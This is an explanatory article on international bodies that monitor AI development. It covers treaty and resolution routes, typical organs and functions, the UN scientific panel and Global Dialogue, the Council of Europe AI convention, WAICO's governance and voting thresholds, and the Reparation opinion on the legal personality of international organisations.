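# Standing international monitoring bodies for AI: legal personality, reporting mandates and enforcement powers

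## What is a standing international monitoring body?

A standing international monitoring body is a permanent institution through which states monitor an activity and report what they learn. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Its inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. Other bodies do comparable work on chemical weapons, finance, labour conditions and human rights. Since 2023, politicians, researchers and AI companies have debated whether artificial intelligence needs a similar body to track who is building the most capable systems, how they are building them and what precautions they are taking.

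A standing institution has no end date. It has its own rules and usually a permanent secretariat, so it goes on working after the officials who set it up have moved to other jobs. A working group, by contrast, consists of officials or experts whom governments convene for a limited task or period, and its mandate lapses unless the governments renew it. For example, twelve officials given eighteen months to agree on a definition of a dangerous AI model are a working group.

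"Monitoring" is the regular collection and assessment of information on what states or companies do. A body's monitoring can range from sending inspectors into a factory to reading what governments submit once a year.

### How states create one

Governments usually create a standing international monitoring body by treaty. They negotiate, sign and ratify a text, called the founding instrument, which lists the body's organs and powers. According to August Reinisch's 2023 report for the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law, almost all international organisations are founded by treaties or other instruments under international law. Two states are enough to found one, whether they call their text a convention, a charter or a statute. A treaty can impose duties, such as admitting inspectors, but only on the states that join it.

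An existing organisation can also create a body by resolution. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025, set up an international scientific panel on AI. This route spares governments the wait for ratification, but a General Assembly resolution cannot by itself oblige a state to open a data centre to inspectors. Such a body normally begins as a subsidiary organ, acting within the parent organisation's legal identity, but it can later become a separate organisation. The UN Industrial Development Organization began as a subsidiary organ of the General Assembly in 1966, separated from the UN in 1979 and became an agency in its own right in 1985.

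A body can also rest on political agreement alone. Leaders or ministers decide to meet regularly, and perhaps to pay for a small office, without a legally binding text. The G7 and the G20 work this way. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a review of proposals for new AI bodies, classes them as informal intergovernmental organisations.

The line between a political agreement and a legal one is not always clear. OPEC, the oil producers' organisation, was created by a resolution that five governments passed at a conference in Baghdad in 1960. It is still an international organisation, because international law governed that resolution. The Bank for International Settlements is a company under Swiss law, but lawyers treat it as an international organisation because it serves public purposes and a treaty endorsed its creation. According to Paparinskis (2023), in *Statement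 of the Chair of the Drafting Committee*, the Commission's drafting committee discussed who can found an organisation and how, but left the difficult case of bodies that rest on non-binding texts for a later commentary.

A body's founding instrument affects whether it has international legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties under international law. A body with personality can make treaties, claim immunities, bring claims and be held responsible for its own wrongful acts. Otherwise, it has to act through a parent organisation or its member states.

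### The usual parts

The International Law Commission's older definition, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2011 Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations* (2011), distinguishes an organisation from a series of meetings by its legal personality and its founding instrument under international law. In 2023 the drafting committee added a requirement that the body have an organ able to form and voice a "will distinct from" that of the member states. Paparinskis reported that some committee members thought "will" and "distinct" too vague for a definition, and that the wording was a compromise. The wording has lasted so far. In *Statement of the Chair of the Drafting Committee*, Fife (2026) reported only an added definition of "private party" and a reordering in that guideline. The Commission adopted the full set of guidelines on first reading on 29 May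 2026, according to the University of Vienna's *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties* (2026).

In practice, an organisation makes decisions through a few standard organs. The League of Nations, founded after the First World War, had an Assembly, a Council and a Permanent Secretariat, and many later bodies follow the same plan.

The plenary is the meeting in which every member has a seat. It typically sets the general direction, approves the budget and admits new members. Governments fill most or all of the seats. In the International Labour Organization, each country sends two delegates for the government, one for employers and one for workers. The World Tourism Organization admits companies as affiliate members. These precedents are somewhat relevant to AI because companies hold much of the information that a monitor would want.

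A plenary that meets once a year cannot supervise daily work, so many bodies also have a smaller council. At the IAEA, the Board of Governors, rather than the annual General Conference, has continuing oversight of operations. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whose proposal Maas and Villalobos summarise, thinks an AI agency should learn from that arrangement.

The secretariat is the body's permanent staff. It sends out questionnaires, keeps files, drafts reports and employs any inspectors the body has. Secretariats vary widely in their responsibilities. The Biological Weapons Convention's Implementation Support Unit has a narrow supporting role, while the IAEA's Department of Safeguards runs the agency's system of declarations, accounting and inspection.

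Many monitoring bodies have an expert panel, often made up of specialists who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. These panels provide technical judgement that, at least in principle, no single government can dictate. The panel on AI that the United Nations set up in 2025 has 40 members.

Few bodies have every part, but some AI proposals come close. Maas and Villalobos describe a proposal by Gutierrez for a body with a forum of member states that decides by supermajority, an external board of experts, a permanent secretariat that can issue alerts about dangerous systems, and an arbitration board where developers can contest those alerts. The voting rule matters because a state can block a finding against itself in a body that works by consensus.

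### Five functions

People who call for an AI watchdog tend to want it to do several different jobs. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), an early and influential example, proposed an authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. These jobs need different powers, and states that would readily accept some of them would resist others.

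In a hypothetical case, a government declares that a company on its territory is about to train a very large AI model, using 100,000 specialised chips in one data centre for ninety days.

*Collecting* information means receiving that declaration in a standard form and filing it with everyone else's. This has some value because other states learn that the run exists and roughly how big it is, although they have only the government's word for it. Running 100,000 chips for ninety days comes to 216 million chip-hours, which they can compare with earlier runs.

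*Verifying* means checking the declaration against evidence that the declaring government does not control. Suppose each chip, with its share of the cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts. The declared run of 100,000 chips should need 150 megawatts. If the inspectors' own meter on the site's power supply reads 225 megawatts, the data centre is running about 150,000 chips. This discrepancy is not yet a violation. The extra 50,000 chips might be doing unrelated work for other customers, and someone has to investigate whether they are.

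*Reporting* means presenting the findings to a named audience. The staff might tell the council in confidence that the declaration doesn't match the meter reading, or they might publish the figures. Many bodies report without verifying, but their reports are then only as reliable as the declarations they are based on.

When *recommending*, the body also gives advice. It might urge the government to correct its declaration and to let outside testers examine the model before release. The government may refuse, because recommendations are not legally binding.

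*Enforcing* means imposing a cost or a loss of rights on a party that has broken a rule. For example, other members might stop selling chips to the country or suspend its vote. The monitor does not have to do this itself. Maas and Villalobos discuss a proposal by Trager and others in which an international organisation would certify whether each country's regulation of AI meets an agreed standard, and its members would impose trade barriers on countries without a certificate.

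None of the five determines whether a run of 150,000 chips was allowed. That depends on a rule, which states have to agree on separately. Much confusion comes from assuming that setting up a monitor also sets the rules. OpenAI's restrictions on deployment require such a rule or a power to make one.

In practice, too, a body may have some of these functions without the others. Under the 2025 resolution, the UN's AI panel is to synthesise and analyse existing research in one annual report, which the UN General Assembly wants to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel therefore collects and reports research, but its task does not include verifying what governments have declared or telling them what to do.

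### Why AI raises the question

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, train the most capable AI models. People in other countries can use these models over the internet, and once a developer releases a model's trained weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), anyone can copy them across borders. A country with no AI developers of its own may therefore be affected by these models without having any authority over the companies that train them.

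Governments rely largely on AI developers to disclose what they are doing. Even a government with a leading developer in its territory often has to ask the company how large a training run was or what a model did in internal tests. Outside researchers have the same difficulty. Bak-Coleman and others, whose proposal for an independent panel on information technology Maas and Villalobos review, point out that people who study digital technologies often cannot get the data at all, whereas climate scientists have rich data and well-understood mechanisms to work with.

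*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that they repeatedly point to the same differences. Private industry dominates AI, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from early on. Software is intangible and changes fast, unlike uranium, which is a physical substance. Governments also lack the shared sense of danger about AI that the bombing of Hiroshima gave them about nuclear weapons. Some of the works propose tracking hardware as a partial solution to the software problem, because the most advanced chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain and are therefore easier to track than an algorithm. This helps with large training runs but does little about model weights that somebody has already released.

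It is not obvious that this justifies a new body. Maas and Villalobos describe several alternatives. A powerful state can influence AI development abroad by regulating its own companies or restricting chip exports. Lawyers can argue that existing international law already covers AI. Existing organisations can extend their mandates. Maas and Villalobos chose to study new institutions because these might be better suited to the novelty and stakes of advanced AI, but they warn that states have lately preferred to extend old norms and adapt old bodies, and that the United States has been moving from treaties towards non-binding agreements. Anyone proposing a treaty organisation modelled on those of the 1950s therefore has to explain why governments would sign it now.

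### From an "IAEA for AI" to seven models

The idea is older than the current wave of AI. In 2018 France and Canada envisaged an intergovernmental panel on AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel, and their plan later became the looser Global Partnership on AI. The public debate took its present form on 22 May 2023, when Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for efforts to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Their agency would cover only projects above some threshold of capability or computing power, leaving smaller projects free of licences and audits. They suggested that companies begin voluntarily.

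Three weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, backed the idea, Reuters reported in *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023). According to the broadcaster SBS, he said that he would favour an agency inspired by the IAEA but that only member states could create one, and he announced plans for an advisory body in the meantime.

Proposals multiplied quickly, under a thicket of similar acronyms. Maas and Villalobos counted 49 of them and sorted them into seven models by function:

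- Scientific consensus-building: a body such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses the evidence, so that governments argue from the same facts.
- Political consensus-building and norm-setting: forums such as the G20 or a treaty's conference of the parties bring states towards a common position, often in the form of non-binding standards.
- Coordination of policy and regulation: an organisation such as the International Civil Aviation Organization aligns national rules and may help countries to apply them.
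- Enforcement of standards or restrictions: an agency such as the IAEA works to prevent the spread or misuse of a dangerous technology, through means such as inspections, licences and bans.
- Stabilisation and emergency response: a body such as the Financial Stability Board looks for weak points in a system, warns of trouble and helps to coordinate the response.
- International joint research: states pool money and scientists in one project, as they do at the physics laboratory CERN.
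- Distribution of benefits and access: an institution such as the vaccine alliance Gavi brings a technology to those who could not otherwise get it, sometimes on conditions.

Several of the seven types of institution monitor for different purposes, though monitoring is not a type of its own. A scientific panel monitors to inform, an enforcement agency to catch violations, and an emergency body to give warning. Two people who support "an international AI monitor" may therefore have very different institutions in mind.

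Proposals for a body modelled on the IAEA have drawn the most criticism. Some critics doubt that inspectors could safeguard AI as they safeguard uranium, and others doubt that states would ever agree to such intrusive oversight. Howard, a critic of centralised control in general, fears that such a body would entrench already powerful AI companies. The IAEA's history also gives reason to worry that a similar body would develop too slowly. The IAEA opened in 1957 and adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, but it took the leading role in non-proliferation only with the treaty of 1968 and got its stronger verification powers only in 1997. Hatz argues that the comparison is useful despite such objections, since learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. That seems right, though it justifies only studying the IAEA, not copying it.

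The scientific model also has sceptics. Roberts notes that almost two decades of international assessments preceded the climate panel, and that experts agree less about some of AI's risks than climate scientists do about theirs. The UN nevertheless took up this model first. Member states agreed on a scientific panel in September 2024 as part of the Global Digital Compact, then spent several months negotiating its terms, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The resolution that set those terms also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the panel presents its annual report.

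## Which international bodies already report on AI?

Three international arrangements come closest to a standing monitor for AI, but only one had begun to report by December 2026. The UN's scientific panel published a preliminary report in July 2026 and presents its work to an annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Council of Europe's AI convention would oblige governments to report on how they apply it, but too few have ratified it for that duty to begin. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in Shanghai, also awaits ratifications, and its main purpose is to spread AI technology. Looser arrangements include the voluntary framework under which companies report to the OECD and the network of national AI institutes.

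In the hypothetical training run described earlier, 100,000 chips were declared, but the power meter reading suggested 150,000. None of the three bodies has the authority to require such a declaration or to read the meter.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly gave the panel's 40 members considerable independence but very little power. They serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes a list after an open call for candidates, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest, and must continue to do so once appointed.

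More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel during a call for candidates that ran for about five weeks in autumn 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The 40 members, 19 women and 21 men, come from universities, companies, civil society and the technical community. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, they elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

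The limit of two members per nationality stops any government from filling the panel with its own experts. Americans and Chinese, whose countries are home to most of the leading developers, can therefore hold at most four of the 40 seats between them.

The resolution that created the panel passed without a vote, but the Assembly voted on the appointments, approving the 40 names by 117 votes to 2 on 12 February 2026. The United States objected strongly, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), while Secretary-General António Guterres called the decision "a foundational step toward global scientific understanding of AI". The objection could not stop the appointments, because the Assembly needs only a simple majority of members present and voting, or two thirds on important questions, and 117 of 119 votes met both thresholds.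 The other 74 of the UN's 193 members voted neither for nor against, but this is weak evidence of wider opposition because delegations miss Assembly votes for many reasons.

Both sides of this dispute can find support in the resolution. The panel may not prescribe policy, so a government that fears UN regulation has little to fear from the panel itself. But the panel's report goes to the Global Dialogue, and the co-chairs of the Dialogue's 2027 session must consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. A persuasive report could shape those talks, so a government that opposes any UN role in governing AI has a reason to object early, even to a panel that only summarises research.

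Besides its annual summary of existing research, the panel can issue thematic briefs and update the Assembly up to twice a year. It can form working groups and consult outside experts informally. The resolution gives it no right to request documents from a company, question a government or test a model. In the hypothetical case, the panel could discuss the training run if the developer had described it in a paper, but would have no official way of finding out about it if the developer had said nothing.

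The United Nations nevertheless calls the panel an early-warning system, which seems optimistic. If a company released a dangerous model in August, a month after the annual report, outside researchers might need until winter to test it and write up their findings. The panel could then summarise their work in a thematic brief or in the next summer's report. This would help governments that do not follow the technical literature, but the researchers would have given the warning first. The panel is better placed to help governments judge which of several conflicting findings to believe.

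The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, about four months after its members first met. The United Nations had planned for the panel to present its first annual report at the Dialogue that month.

The panel has no budget of its own. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources and mandates" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, which includes people from two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO. The secretariat provides logistical and other help when the panel asks for it, but does not direct the scientific work. No UN office reviews or approves the findings.

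Governments approve the UN climate panel's summary for policymakers line by line. The AI panel doesn't need this approval, so it can publish a finding that a powerful state dislikes. But governments find it harder to dismiss a text they have approved, so the AI panel's independence may leave it with less influence.

The panel's permanence is also not guaranteed. The United Nations describes it as a standing mechanism, unlike the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group that the Secretary-General convened in 2023 and that finished in 2024 after proposing the panel. The resolution sets no end date, but it lets the Assembly decide whether the panel and the Dialogue should continue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement behind both. That review is due in 2027 and the first members' terms run until early 2029, so the Assembly could close or redesign the panel before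 those terms end.

### The Global Dialogue

The Dialogue is the panel's main audience. It meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York, and brings together all UN member states, along with companies, academics, technical experts and civil society. The United Nations launched it on 25 September 2025 and scheduled its first working session for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva, alongside the ITU's AI for Good summit.

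The Dialogue lasts only two days, and five-minute speeches from all 193 governments would take 16 hours. The programme also has to include the panel's presentation and thematic discussions, and the resolution lists seven subjects, among them safe and trustworthy systems, human rights, open-source models and help for countries with little computing power. The panel and the Dialogue both cover only non-military AI, so presumably neither covers data centres that a government classes as military.

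The written result of each session is a summary by its two co-chairs, whom the President of the General Assembly appoints. Governments do not negotiate the summary, so they can ignore it without breaking a commitment. The consultations planned for 2027 should carry more political weight, because the co-chairs will seek language that governments can agree on. The outcome will contribute to the review of the Global Digital Compact.

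The international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras argues that the UN's initiatives cannot lead to binding regulation of AI, and notes that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty. This fairly describes 2026, but "cannot" is too strong. The General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration on the use of outer space in 1963, and states turned much of it into the Outer Space Treaty four years later. This precedent shows only that a non-binding declaration can lead to a treaty, and the AI talks have not yet produced even an agreed declaration of principles for a treaty.

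### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* describes it as the first legally binding international instrument on AI. Countries outside Europe can join. Parties promise to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

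The European Union ratified the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 15 May 2026, at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, as the Council of Europe announced at the time. Magliveras, writing after July 2026, nevertheless says that nobody has ratified it. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the European Parliament's vote, which passed by 455 to 101 with 74 abstentions, as consent to the EU's signature. But the EU had already signed in September 2024 and still needed the Parliament's consent to become a party.

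The Dutch Treaty Database's page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* is the most complete record of who has signed and ratified the convention. As of 23 October 2026, it listed 21 signatories: the EU and 20 states. Fifteen of the states belong to the Council of Europe, and the other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified the convention.

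Signing the convention expresses an intention to join, but only those that ratify it must report, and only once it is in force. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by Council of Europe members. Since the EU is not a member, at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from member states such as Norway, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

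The convention then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if four states had ratified in the last week of October, it would not enter into force until 1 February 2027, so it is not in force in December 2026.

The Council of the EU's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) reproduces the convention's text, which provides three ways to monitor the parties: they report to one another, meet in a conference, and each arrange domestic oversight.

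Each party has to report to the conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. If the convention did enter into force on 1 February 2027, the first reports would be due by early 2029. Each report has to describe what the party has done to apply the convention to public authorities and private companies. The conference decides the format of the reports.

These reports therefore cover government policy. In its first report, the EU might explain how its AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems in the European market, protects people from discriminatory hiring software, but it would not have to disclose how many chips a laboratory is using. The convention also excludes national defence and does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect national security. It excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless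 testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It would therefore usually not cover large training runs before release, which are what many supporters of an AI monitor most want to know about.

Parties can also choose whether to apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen to apply the principles and Ukraine to take other measures, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The EU will apply the principles through the AI Act to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in its territory. This flexibility makes it easier for countries with different legal systems to join, but their reports will be hard to compare. If Norway and Ukraine both reported full compliance, they could mean different things by it.

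The conference of the parties to the Council of Europe's AI convention will discuss problems with the convention, exchange information and consider amendments. It can recommend how parties should interpret and apply the text, hold public hearings and help settle disputes amicably. It cannot inspect a company or punish a party. The Council of Europe's secretariat will support it, so the convention creates no separate organisation with its own staff. Parties from outside the Council of Europe will have to contribute to the costs.

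Most of the checking would happen at national level. Each party must set up or designate at least one oversight body that works independently and impartially and has the powers, expertise and resources it needs. A national regulator with those powers could demand a company's records, which the conference cannot do. Governments therefore do not have to admit foreign inspectors. But the conference would depend on each government's account of its own regulator, and a government that underfunded its regulator would be unlikely to say much about it. Reports from civil society groups could help fill the gap if the conference considered them at its hearings.

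### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization". Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed the agreement on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

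Other late arrivals soon brought the number of countries to 37. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists them all in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*: 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. By 9 November there were 38, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman told reporters (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*).

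Of the 37 states that SESEC names as signatories to WAICO's agreement, only Georgia has also signed the Council of Europe's convention. The United States has signed the convention but not WAICO's agreement, and China has done the opposite. Even if every current signatory ratified, neither text would bring the two main AI powers into the same reporting system.

WAICO does not yet exist in law, although the Chinese government calls its 38 signatories founding members. Its agreement enters into force after three ratifications. China's National People's Congress Standing Committee approved ratification on 6 November 2026 (*全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement soon afterwards, according to Kazakov's report of 18 November, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). The Russian foreign ministry then had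 to notify China. These are the only two approvals known so far, so WAICO seems to need one more.

Magliveras has gone through the agreement article by article. Article 2 sets out four purposes: to make human-centred AI available to all, to expand cooperation in a non-discriminatory environment, to narrow the gap in access to the technology, and to address AI's risks together. Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI and gives it six functions:

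- running a platform that matches members' needs for AI with what other members can supply;
- helping members to build up their skills and capacity;
- coordinating development strategies, governance rules and technical standards;
- supporting joint research and open-source software;
- promoting global governance of AI in step with the UN's work;
- cooperating with other international organisations.

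This list does not include monitoring, and Magliveras describes no article that would let WAICO demand data from its members, inspect their laboratories or publish findings about them. His commentary mentions no clause on legal personality, although he treats WAICO as an organisation distinct from its members.

WAICO might still collect some information. Members that coordinate their rules have to tell one another what those rules are, and a platform for matching supply with demand needs data on who has spare computing power. According to SESEC, WAICO's decision-making Council may create subsidiary bodies and working groups. One of these could run a voluntary system of declarations, though without any means of verifying them. Anything more intrusive would be hard to reconcile with WAICO's emphasis on respect for national sovereignty.

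Magliveras thinks that WAICO could issue legally binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty. The functions he lists do not obviously support this. An organisation can coordinate rules and build consensus by persuasion, but it would normally need a clear basis in its founding agreement to impose obligations on its members.

The Council meets in an annual plenary session and elects a chairperson. The agreement does not specify the chairperson's powers. A secretariat carries out the Council's decisions. The Council may admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. Any state can apply to join, and the agreement sets no conditions on the state's AI industry or laws. According to SESEC, WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance after the signing.

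WAICO members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services. A country in a class worth ten units pays ten times as much as a country in a class worth one. The Council may adjust a country's contribution for its level of development and ability to pay. Magliveras is unsure why the founders chose this model. The scale sets only how members share the cost, and no total budget has become public.

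WAICO may also take money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, or earn revenue from joint projects. The Council must approve each outside contribution, and none may distort WAICO's purposes. If WAICO ever began to assess AI developers, it could be judging its own donors, but company funding is less of a problem for an organisation that arranges training courses.

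A member can leave WAICO by giving at least one year's written notice, but it still owes any unpaid contributions. This notice period is common in international organisations. If WAICO ever produced critical reports, a member that disliked one could lawfully leave.

Observers disagree about what WAICO is for. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 warns that it could make China's state-centred approach to governing AI seem normal by convening governments, training officials and setting technical standards. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, an institute that studies Asia, sees WAICO mostly as a container for work that China already does with individual countries, and thinks it is a mistake to view it mainly as a rule-making body. She expects Chinese standards to spread through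 infrastructure and AI models more than through documents.

Blablová's account fits the evidence better so far. China has promised training, regional cooperation centres and an AI-powered weather warning system, and in November its foreign ministry again stressed practical cooperation with developing countries. But the two views are compatible, because officials who learn about AI safety in Shanghai may go home and write rules that resemble China's. Blablová also suggests that WAICO could make users in many countries safer if it encouraged stricter testing. She cites studies that found some leading Chinese models easier to manipulate into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones.

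### How WAICO would take decisions

WAICO's Council must first seek consensus. If every effort to reach it fails, the Council can vote, provided that at least two thirds of all member states take part in the session. A proposal then needs two thirds of the members "present and voting". Only states that have joined are members, so the 38 signatures do not count toward either threshold until ratifications follow.

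The quorum is two thirds of the 29 members, which rounds up to 20. If exactly 20 attend and all of them vote, a proposal needs 14 votes, because two thirds of 20 is 13.33. Magliveras gives the number as 13, but that is only 65%.

Abstentions change the result. In most international organisations, a member that abstains counts as present but not as voting. If WAICO's Council follows this practice, one abstention among the 20 leaves 19 voters. Two thirds of 19 is 12.67, and 13 votes are then enough. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

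| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only the quorum attends and all vote | Votes needed if one of them abstains | Votes needed if all members attend and vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 13 | 20 |
| 37 | 25 | 17 | 16 | 25 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 17 | 26 |

A proposal passes if it receives at least two thirds of the votes cast for or against it, which means that at least twice as many members must vote for it as against it. Abstentions are not counted. If 20 of the 29 members attend and ten abstain, a proposal can therefore pass by seven votes to three, although seven is less than a quarter of the membership.

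If WAICO monitored its members in future, strict consensus would let a member block a critical finding about itself. Under WAICO's rule, the member would need allies, because blocking the finding would take seven votes against if 20 members voted, or 13 if all 37 did. A government with many trading partners on the Council might find those votes easily. It could also lose if friendly governments abstained, which is easier diplomatically than voting against the finding but does not help to block it.

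Magliveras is most worried about WAICO's early period, when it may have only three members. The quorum would be two, and he warns that a single vote in favour could carry a decision. That could happen only if the other member present abstains. If one votes for and the other against, the proposal gets only half the votes and fails. If all three vote, two can outvote the third.

His broader concern is sound. The Council adopts the financial regulations, sets the scale of contributions and will presumably write its own rules of procedure. Two governments could settle all of this before most signatories have ratified. Later members would then need a two-thirds majority to change any of it, so in a Council of 37 with everyone voting, 13 members could keep the original rules in place.

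## Can a monitoring body have legal personality?

Yes, states can give a monitoring body international legal personality, and it may have this status even if its founding treaty doesn't mention it. The IAEA, for example, makes agreements with governments in its own name, although its Statute does not expressly grant it international personality. Legal personality alone does not give a body the right to inspect anything or protect its inspectors from lawsuits, so its founders have to provide for both separately.

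### How the United Nations became a legal person

In September 1948, members of Lehi, a Zionist militant group, assassinated Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The General Assembly then asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether the UN could claim compensation from a state responsible for harm to a UN agent. Judge Alejandro Alvarez thought it could, but conceded that the law until then had allowed only states to bring international claims.

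The International Court of Justice's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949) is an advisory opinion, so it does not bind states, but lawyers still start from it when discussing the legal personality of international organisations. The judges first set out what bringing a claim involves: protesting, asking for an enquiry, negotiating and, if the other side consents, going to a tribunal. They reasoned that the UN could do these things only if it had rights of its own that its members had to respect. They called this "international personality".

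The UN Charter has no clause granting the UN international legal personality, so the International Court of Justice looked at what the founders had designed the UN to do. They had given it organs and special tasks, and required members to assist it and carry out the Security Council's decisions. The UN also had legal capacity and immunities in every member's territory, and could make agreements with its members. A 1946 convention on its privileges and immunities already created rights and duties between the UN and each participating state. The court found it difficult to see how such a convention could operate unless both parties were international persons.

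The judges concluded that the UN had "a large measure of international personality", but was not a state, let alone a "super-state". Whereas a state has all the rights and duties that international law recognises, the UN has only those that follow from its purposes and functions, as stated or implied in its founding documents and developed in practice.

The judges still had to show that the UN's rights included the right to bring this claim. They reasoned that 58 foreign ministries could not act together every time somebody harmed the UN, so the members must have given it the capacity to bring claims itself. All 15 judges agreed that it could claim for its own losses, such as the cost of replacing an official on a distant mission.

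The judges split 11 to 4 over whether the UN could also claim for the harm to the victim or the victim's family, a power that the Charter does not mention. The majority inferred this power from the UN's work, which includes sending people on dangerous missions. Agents who had to rely on their own governments for protection might not act independently of them. This is the classic example of an implied power, one that a body holds because its functions require it. Judge Green Hackworth dissented on this point because he thought that a power could be implied only if the UN needed it to exercise a power that the Charter expressly granted.

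Finally, the judges asked whether the UN could bring a claim against a non-member state. This mattered because Israel, the most likely target of a claim over Bernadotte's death, joined only a month after the opinion. The judges answered in a single sentence that fifty states, representing the vast majority of the international community, could create an entity with "objective international personality", which exists for non-members too.

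In the opinion, the judges inferred the UN's personality from its rights, then inferred a further right from that personality and, mainly, from the UN's functions. The reliance on functions makes the reasoning less circular than it can seem. An AI monitor could make the same argument. If its treaty obliged members to admit its staff to data centres and allowed it to make agreements with them, it would hold rights against its members even if the treaty never used the word "personality". A body whose only task was to host an annual conference would have a much weaker case.

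### Three accounts of where personality comes from

Lawyers have disagreed ever since about why this reasoning works. According to the will theory, a body is a legal person because its founders intended it to be one, and judges look for that intention in the treaty. Under the objective theory, which the Norwegian lawyer Finn Seyersted developed, a body has personality once it has organs that can act separately from its members, whatever its founders intended. Jan Klabbers, a scholar of international organisations, has described a presumption. If a body does things that only an international person can do, such as making treaties, others may treat it as one until somebody shows otherwise.

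The three theories usually lead to the same conclusion. They lead to different ones if, for example, the founders of an AI monitor declare that it has no legal personality, but it later signs access agreements with several governments in its own name. Under the will theory, it is not a legal person unless its members have since changed their minds. Under the objective theory, it is one if its organs are independent in practice. The presumption theory is less clear, because the agreements support the presumption of personality and the founders' declaration counts against it.

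Under the will theory, a state that never joined can also say that other governments' intentions do not bind it, whereas under the objective theory it has to accept the monitor as a legal person. The 1949 opinion supports the objective answer for the UN, but it is unclear how far this extends. Breuer (2011) explains in *Die Völkerrechtspersönlichkeit Internationaler Organisationen* that the traditional view treats the UN as an exception because of its role in keeping the peace. An AI organisation with 38 members, the number that have signed WAICO's agreement, would include only a fifth of the UN's 193 members, so it could not simply rely on the argument about fifty states.

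The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the responsibility of international organizations, with commentaries* (2011) interpret the Court more generously, as setting no strict requirements for personality and appearing to favour objective personality in general. In practice, a monitor can often avoid the problem by signing an access agreement with a non-member state, which will then find it hard to argue that the monitor does not exist in law.

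The Commission's definition requires a body to have a treaty or other founding instrument under international law and "its own international legal personality", where "own" means distinct from that of the member states. The definition does not settle which theory is right. It allows members other than states, so a body could admit AI companies without losing its status, as long as it also had states as members.

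The definition excludes bodies created under national law. The World Conservation Union falls outside it, even though its members include more than 70 states. So does the Institut du Monde Arabe, which 20 states set up as a French foundation. If governments registered an AI monitor as a Swiss foundation, it would also be excluded unless they later adopted a treaty or other international instrument for it.

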